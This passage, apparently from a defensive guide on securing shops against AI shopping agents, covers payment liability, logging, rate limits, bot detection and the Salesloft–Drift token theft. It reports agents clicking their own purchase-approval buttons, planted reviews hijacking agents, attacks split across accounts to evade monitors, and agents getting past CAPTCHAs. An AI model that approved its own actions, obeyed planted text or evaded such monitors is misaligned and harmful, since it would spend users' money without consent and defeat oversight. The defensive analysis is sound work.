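- The total exceeds her limit, or she never set one.
- The order goes to a new address.
- The shop can't take the goods back, or they work like cash, as gift cards do.
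- The agent chose the product from a vague description, such as "a good one".

An order that matches a signed product number, price limit and address doesn't need another question.

The confirmation has to require something the agent can't produce. In Biometric Update, Vuppala argues that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button, as agents did in Hossen's tests. For riskier actions, Vuppala recommends a biometric check or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key that a person's device normally uses only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, but it could enter a PIN that Ana has told it.

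A fingerprint shows that a person approved a purchase, but not that she understood it. The camera buyer in Aviv and colleagues' demonstration could see the $80 maximum and approved it because the seller had supplied a reassuring reason. The confirmation screen should therefore leave out text written by the agent or the seller's marketing staff. It should state the product, the exact total or maximum, the recipient and the address, and flag any missing limit. Aviv and colleagues would also have the screen refuse a maximum above the one the user originally stated, but the trusted surface would need to get that original figure from a source other than the agent's draft.

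The buyer's approval should cover only the order shown on the screen and expire soon if unused. If the agent then changes the address, the shop has to ask for approval again.

### Who pays under existing law

In the United States, who bears the loss depends heavily on how Ana pays. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. According to Mondaq, if she gave the agent her credentials, the law presumes that she authorized the payment, even if the agent did more than she intended. She is better protected once she has told the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

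The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z govern credit cards. A charge counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that it reasonably looked to others as though Ana had given permission, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Ana can still dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the shop usually bears that loss.

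Companies have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour even an unauthorized payment. A company whose hijacked agent passes the procedure may therefore have no claim against its bank.

In the European Union, PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for many payments, typically with two separate proofs such as a phone and a fingerprint. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that authenticating a transaction moves liability for fraud from the shop to the card issuer. This shift doesn't help the shop when a real customer authenticates a payment, receives the goods and disputes the charge anyway. The issuer then has to judge what the customer intended, using evidence such as delivery confirmation and earlier undisputed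 purchases from the same device.

Agents make that judgment harder. If Ana authenticates an open mandate on Monday and her agent buys the filters on Thursday, she has proved her identity but has never seen the basket. Mekkaoui asks how an issuer can verify a purchase that no human consciously made, and European payment law has no obvious answer.

The table applies these rules, and a promise by American Express, to two mistakes at Ana's shop. The entries are inferences about who would probably bear the loss first, because Greenwood's *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* finds no definitive ruling on who is responsible for an agent's mistaken purchase.

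| How Ana paid | The agent misread her request | A planted review hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| US bank account | Ana, unless the shop accepts a return | Disputed, since the bank can still argue that she supplied the credentials |
| US credit card | Often the shop, if she rejects the goods | The shop or the issuer, depending on whether the agent had apparent authority |
| EU card, with strong authentication | Ana or the shop, depending on the evidence | The issuer, if it accepts that this was fraud |
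| American Express, once its protection applies | American Express, if her instruction was specific | Handled as fraud, not as agent error |

### What the networks have changed

American Express has made the clearest promise to cover losses from agents' errors. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by such an error if the agent is registered and sends the customer's authenticated instruction. *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026) reports that the company would also protect merchants from chargebacks, the reversals that follow a successful dispute, when the agent was at fault. The company would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud.

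The company describes the promised protection as coming "in the future", and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. ABC Money quotes terms under which claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, with "best" and "really nice" as examples. The woman who asked for the best deal on running shoes might therefore get nothing, although this is the kind of request people give to assistants. American Express told Mușat that it was adding to existing dispute and fraud rules, not redefining who is liable.

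Visa's rules add duties for agent providers but don't settle a user's claim against a provider. Mondaq expects a provider that complies to avoid network fines, but its customers could still sue it for breaking a contract or exceeding their instructions. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity doesn't settle the question either, because it left tort claims aside and concerned a shop's complaint rather than a customer's. Ana's best protection against her provider may be its terms of service, which she should read before connecting a card. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* describes an unresolved contest between payment companies over who pays for an authorized agent's mistake.

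Better evidence won't always favour the customer. If Ana approves a mandate for $80 because planted text misled her agent, she has given her bank signed proof that she agreed to $80. Without the mandate, she could argue that nobody had asked her. A network that relies on mandates in disputes should also accept evidence of what the customer originally asked for, such as her message to the agent, and require providers to keep that evidence.

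Ana's shop should keep the signed basket, both receipts, any mandate it received and proof of delivery for as long as a customer can dispute the charge. But for a $36 box of the wrong filters, offering a free return will probably cost the shop less than winning a dispute.

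## Detecting abuse and withdrawing access

Ana's shop can resolve one order of wrong filters with a free return. But if the same agent orders the wrong filters for 300 customers in a week, the shop has to notice the pattern, find the cause and stop it. Most of the checks described so far apply to one call at a time, so every call can pass while the damage adds up.

### What each log entry should contain

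The shop should log every call, including the ones it refuses. Besides the time, each entry needs seven items.

| Item | Entry for Ana's order | What it helps the shop find out |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her customer number | Whose account to protect or question |
| Agent | The copy of the agent she connected | Whether one copy misbehaved or all of them |
| Agent provider | The registered company | Whom to call |
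| Authority relied on | An identifier for her token, and its limits | Whether she had allowed the purchase |
| Operation | Place an order | What the agent tried to do |
| Object | The checkout, product and delivery address | Whose money or data the call affected |
| Result | Accepted, $38.90, with the order number | Whether the call did any harm |

A detector that sees only operations, and not their objects, such as an email's recipient, can't always tell theft from ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested such a detector. It flagged every harmless session in which an agent looked up a stored fact, such as a deadline, before emailing its team. An agent stealing data also reads and then sends, and only the recipient's address differs.

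Logging the object of each call, such as the order number, also lets the shop work out whom to warn. Suppose a developer accidentally removes the ownership check from the returns tool, and nobody notices for nine days. The shop can search the log for calls on orders that didn't belong to the user, and write to the customers who placed them. If the log left out the order number, the shop would have to warn everyone who had ever placed an order.

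Refused calls are useful because they show what someone tried. Five hundred "not found" results in an hour are a strong sign that Ben is guessing order numbers.

The log should store an identifier for each token instead of the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token. It can't include Ana's original sentence because the shop never receives it. The shop can return a reference number with each reply and require the agent provider to store it, so the two companies can match their records after a complaint.

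### Counting by user, agent or provider

A rate limit caps the number of calls in a period, and a value limit caps the money or goods those calls can move. The shop needs both, because a thief could spend $5,000 in one call, while a scraper could copy the catalogue in a million calls without spending anything.

A rate limit should count requests over a sliding period, such as the previous 60 seconds. If the count instead resets at the start of each minute, an agent limited to 60 reads per minute can make 60 just before the reset and 60 just after, for a total of 120 within two seconds.

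Suppose the shop allows 60 reads a minute for each customer and 6,000 for each provider. A scraper builds his own agent, opens 1,000 accounts and makes five reads a minute from each. Each account stays well under its limit, and the total of 5,000 stays under the provider limit, so he can make 7.2 million reads a day. Meanwhile, 2,000 honest customers use a popular agent at the same time, each making ten reads a minute. Their total of 20,000 is more than three times the provider limit, so the shop starts refusing their reads.

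| Count by | What the limit stops | What it misses | Honest callers it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One account making too many calls | An abuser with many accounts | An assistant who orders for a whole office |
| Agent | One copy that is stuck in a loop | A user who connects several agents | An agent comparing hundreds of products |
| Provider | A surge after a faulty update or a stolen key | A small agent built for scraping | Customers of a popular agent |

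Monitoring activity only in total or only one conversation at a time isn't enough to detect abuse. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a total across agents hides which users are responsible for the load. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes how an attacker can split a harmful task among many accounts so that a monitor reading one conversation at a time finds nothing wrong.

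The shop could make a provider's limit proportional to the number of that provider's customers who have bought something before. The popular agent would then get a high limit, and the scraper's limit would be close to zero until he had paid for an order from each of his 1,000 accounts. The shop can also look for accounts that share a payment card or that read neighbouring pages of the catalogue in turn. When a caller reaches a limit, the shop should state how long to wait, because a legitimate agent may otherwise retry at once and add to the load.

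Value limits work best against simple overspending. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested detectors on synthetic agent payments modelled on real ones. The detectors caught 90% of sessions that exceeded an agent's spending limit, but only 53% of those that split a payment to stay under the limit and 11% of those that made payments too quickly. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and were testing their own detectors. With about 30 sessions of each kind, each figure could be off by 19 percentage points.

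Srivastava and Paul compare each agent's spending with its own history, which works well when customers have very different habits. But a new customer has no history, and a patient abuser can raise spending slowly until a large theft looks normal.

### Telling agents from people

The shop can try to recognise agents on its web pages by how they behave. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. The students' pointers moved across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted their text, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys.

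A classifier trained on these habits sorted visits by type with an F1 score of 0.999. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses visits of a type or labels other visits as that type. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details of the browser raised it to at least 0.93. But the students used their own computers, and none happened to have the same browser details as an agent. An agent working in Ana's own browser could be much harder to distinguish from Ana.

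*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a classifier could name the tool behind each visit, or recognise a person, from different kinds of evidence. The classifier was right 60% of the time using only the network address, 45% using only the way the visitor's software sets up encryption, 93% using browser details, and 99% using everything. An agent that calls an MCP server doesn't load a page, so the shop can't collect most of the browser details. Using the address and encryption together, the classifier was right 81% of the time.

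The same study found that two agents, OpenClaw and Claude's Chrome extension, got past every anti-bot defence the researchers tried, including CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents they tested, probably because that agent identifies itself. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid service.

Classifiers also need time to identify a client reliably. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents, older crawlers and people without error in a controlled test, but the F1 score was just over 0.60 after three requests, the number of calls Ana's entire order took.

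Every caller on an agent-facing interface is a program, so a shop may instead want to separate agents from simple scripts, which can send junk requests at almost no cost. Xu and Li (2026) tried this in *Proof-of-Agentness* on 600 visits to a simulated shop's web pages, with some of the scripts posing as people or agents.

| Classifier | Scripts mistaken for agents (of 360) | Agents mistaken for scripts (of 216) | People misidentified (of 24) |
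|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47 (13%) | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 46 (13%) | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 7 (3%) | 0 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absence of errors on human visits is weak evidence, because all 24 visits came from four participants. Even if 24 different people had made the visits, finding no errors would be consistent with a true error rate of about 12%.

Xu and Li also tested a challenge in which the caller reads a report of roughly 800 words and answers a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly overall, while two scripts scored 21% and 4%. A challenge like this would make mass abuse more expensive. But Ben's agent would pass it, and a scraper could use a model to answer one question and then go back to his script.

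### Telling abuse from ordinary use

Even a perfect agent detector wouldn't show whether an agent was doing anything wrong. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of workplace computers, compared an agent with a "behavioural twin" that ran the same script and differed only in the remote service it contacted. Rules based on behavior alone had to flag both or neither. Behavior can't show whether an employer has authorized a tool, because that depends on the tool's identity and the employer's policy. Nor can it show whether Ana asked for a gift card or a planted review made her agent buy one.

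The shop could scan for planted instructions in the text its tools return. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that such detectors flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. Two detectors would have stopped 69% and 60% of the harmless tasks in one benchmark. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of that benchmark's tool outputs but only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so the shop should test a detector on its own tools' outputs before relying on it. The shop should also check that the detector catches planted instructions, since a detector that flags nothing raises no false alarms.

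Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 6.5% of clean sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. They caught 26% of attacks when the researchers allowed 1% of clean sessions to go to review, 44% at 5% or 10%, and 69% at 20%. A vendor's advertised catch rate is therefore incomplete without the false-alarm rate.

### Ten false alarms for each correct one

Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, much better than the fraud results above.

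| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or 9%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary requests, but ordinary requests outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1. If the shop automatically blocked every flagged request, it would refuse about ten honest requests for each abusive one.

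The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 10,000 of the million requests were abusive, half of the alarms would be correct. With the original 1,000 abusive requests, the shop could wrongly flag only about one in 9,000 ordinary requests if 90% of its alarms were to be correct.

A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 91% of the requests that both flagged would be abusive. But two detectors that both react to speed will make many of the same mistakes. Treating an alarm from any one detector as sufficient increases false alarms. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean traffic, together sent 47% of it to review.

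The shop should therefore block automatically only when it has established a fact, such as that the order belongs to another customer or the token has expired. If an alarm indicates only a probability of abuse, the shop should do something milder, such as slow its responses, lower a limit or ask Ana a question on her phone.

Having staff check all 10,980 alarms would take 366 hours at two minutes each. Srivastava and Paul assume that each review costs $1, about 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in their data. The shop can afford $1 to check a suspicious $38.90 order, but not to check a catalogue search. For searches, it should wait until several alarms involve the same account or agent, then review them together.

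### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes sales software. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they stored customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft kept these tokens in its own systems, so anyone who broke in could also reach its customers' data.

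According to the company, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The attacker later entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues investigated the theft for Google and reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the attacker used the tokens from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker counted the records in each company's Salesforce account, exported large amounts of data, and then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. The attacker deleted records of the export jobs, but the event logs survived, so companies could still see what had happened. A service should likewise keep its logs where no agent's credentials can alter them.

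On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. By then, the attacker had had access for at least ten days, and possibly twelve. On 28 August, the investigators confirmed that on 9 August the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection.

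The investigators' report gives no count of the organisations affected by the theft, but Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 that were potentially affected. The Hacker News also reported that, by September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number may lie anywhere between these figures, since some companies may have found no theft and others may not have announced one.

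The investigators published the network addresses and program names used in the malicious calls. Many of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A service that knew which addresses Drift normally used could have paused Drift's tokens when calls came from Tor. Requiring a signature that matched each token would have given stronger protection, unless the attacker also stole the signing key.

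### Short-lived tokens, revocation lists and shared signals

A short-lived access token expires even if nobody notices that it was stolen. The provider usually also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens so that Ana doesn't have to sign in every ten minutes.

The shop can keep a revocation list of the tokens it has cancelled and check it on every call. This can end a long-lived token early, but only after someone discovers that the token was stolen. Some services save time by copying the list to each server every few minutes, so a cancelled token keeps working until the next copy.

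Shared security signals are messages in which one company warns others that an account or credential is no longer safe. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives these messages a standard format. They help the shop learn of a theft at the agent provider, but the shop still has to revoke the token.

Larsen and colleagues don't give the lifetimes of Drift's tokens. The table is instead based on a hypothetical theft, in which a thief copies a token from the provider of Ana's agent as soon as the shop issues it, then uses it to make 60 reads a minute. In every row but the last, the shop discovers the theft after 12 days, the time between the first known misuse of Drift's tokens and their revocation.

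| What the thief has | What ends his access | Longest exposure | Possible reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute token | Expiry | 10 minutes | 600 |
| A 30-day token | Expiry only | 30 days | 2,592,000 |
| A 30-day token | A revocation list | 12 days | 1,036,800 |
| A ten-minute token and its refresh token | Revoking the refresh token | 12 days and 10 minutes | 1,037,400 |
| A 30-day token | A warning from the provider after two days, then revocation | 2 days | 172,800 |

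The ten-minute token cuts the longest exposure by a factor of 4,320, but a stolen refresh token removes nearly all of this benefit. According to The Hacker News, the Drift attacker also stole refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much. Providers should store refresh tokens separately and under stronger protection, and services should accept each one only once. The shop will then detect the reuse if the thief and the honest agent both try the same refresh token.

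Short token lifetimes also increase the load on the authorization server and make its outages more disruptive. If 100,000 agents were active at once, ten-minute tokens would require about 167 renewals a second, and an outage would stop every agent within ten minutes. Ana's shop could use ten-minute tokens for orders, longer ones for catalogue searches, and a revocation list for both.

A signal's usefulness depends on what its sender knows. When Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens, it believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. A signal sent that day about Salesforce alone would not have warned Google about the email tokens, but one reporting every token held by Drift as stolen would have. The email theft had already happened, but an earlier warning could have prevented further theft. The shop also has to check who sent each signal, because an attacker could use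 a forged one to shut out thousands of customers.

### Narrow, suspend, revoke, notify, restore

Suppose agents from one provider suddenly place orders for 40 different customers, all going to the same new address. The shop can take the following steps, moving to the next as the evidence gets stronger.

1. Narrow the agents' access. The shop lets them search but holds new orders until customers confirm them. This does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.
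2. Suspend the tokens involved. The shop stops accepting them for a fixed period, such as 24 hours, holds the parcels and preserves the logs. If staff find nothing wrong, the tokens work again without anyone having to reconnect.
3. Revoke the credentials. If someone has stolen them, the shop cancels the access tokens, the refresh tokens and any tokens that other agents obtained from them. If the thief also has the provider's signing key, the shop stops accepting that key.
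4. Notify the customers, the provider and any other service at risk. The shop tells each customer which orders or records the calls touched and what to do next. It writes to customers directly, because a hijacked agent might alter or hide the message.
5. Restore access after the provider has fixed the cause. Customers approve new tokens, and the agents start with low limits.

Confirmed theft justifies going straight to revocation. Restoring access can then take weeks. SecurityWeek reports that the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft returned on 7 September, 18 days after the companies revoked Drift's tokens.

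The shop must also choose whose access to withdraw. If Ben is using an ordinary agent to read strangers' orders, the shop should act against his account and leave the agent's other users alone. If a planted review has hijacked Ana's agent, the shop should revoke that agent's token and remove the review. It should cut off a whole provider only when the provider is malicious, has lost control of its credentials or can't stop the harm.

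Some of the people a shop cuts off will have done nothing wrong. The notice should state which rule or alarm led to the decision and link to an appeal that a person reads. Ten working days may be acceptable for a dispute with a provider, but a customer who relies on an agent because of a disability needs an answer within a day. The reviewer should be able to see the log entries and restore access at once. If a full explanation could help fraudsters avoid detection, the shop can withhold the exact threshold and still tell the customer which orders caused concern.

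Providers also need an appeal process. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a test in which some merchants' sites refused automated visitors, even though the visitors identified themselves, kept to about one request a second and never tried to open a basket or log in.

The shop should count how many appeals succeed for each alarm and switch off automatic action for alarms that are often wrong. Many customers won't bother to appeal, so staff should also check a random sample of the cases nobody appealed.
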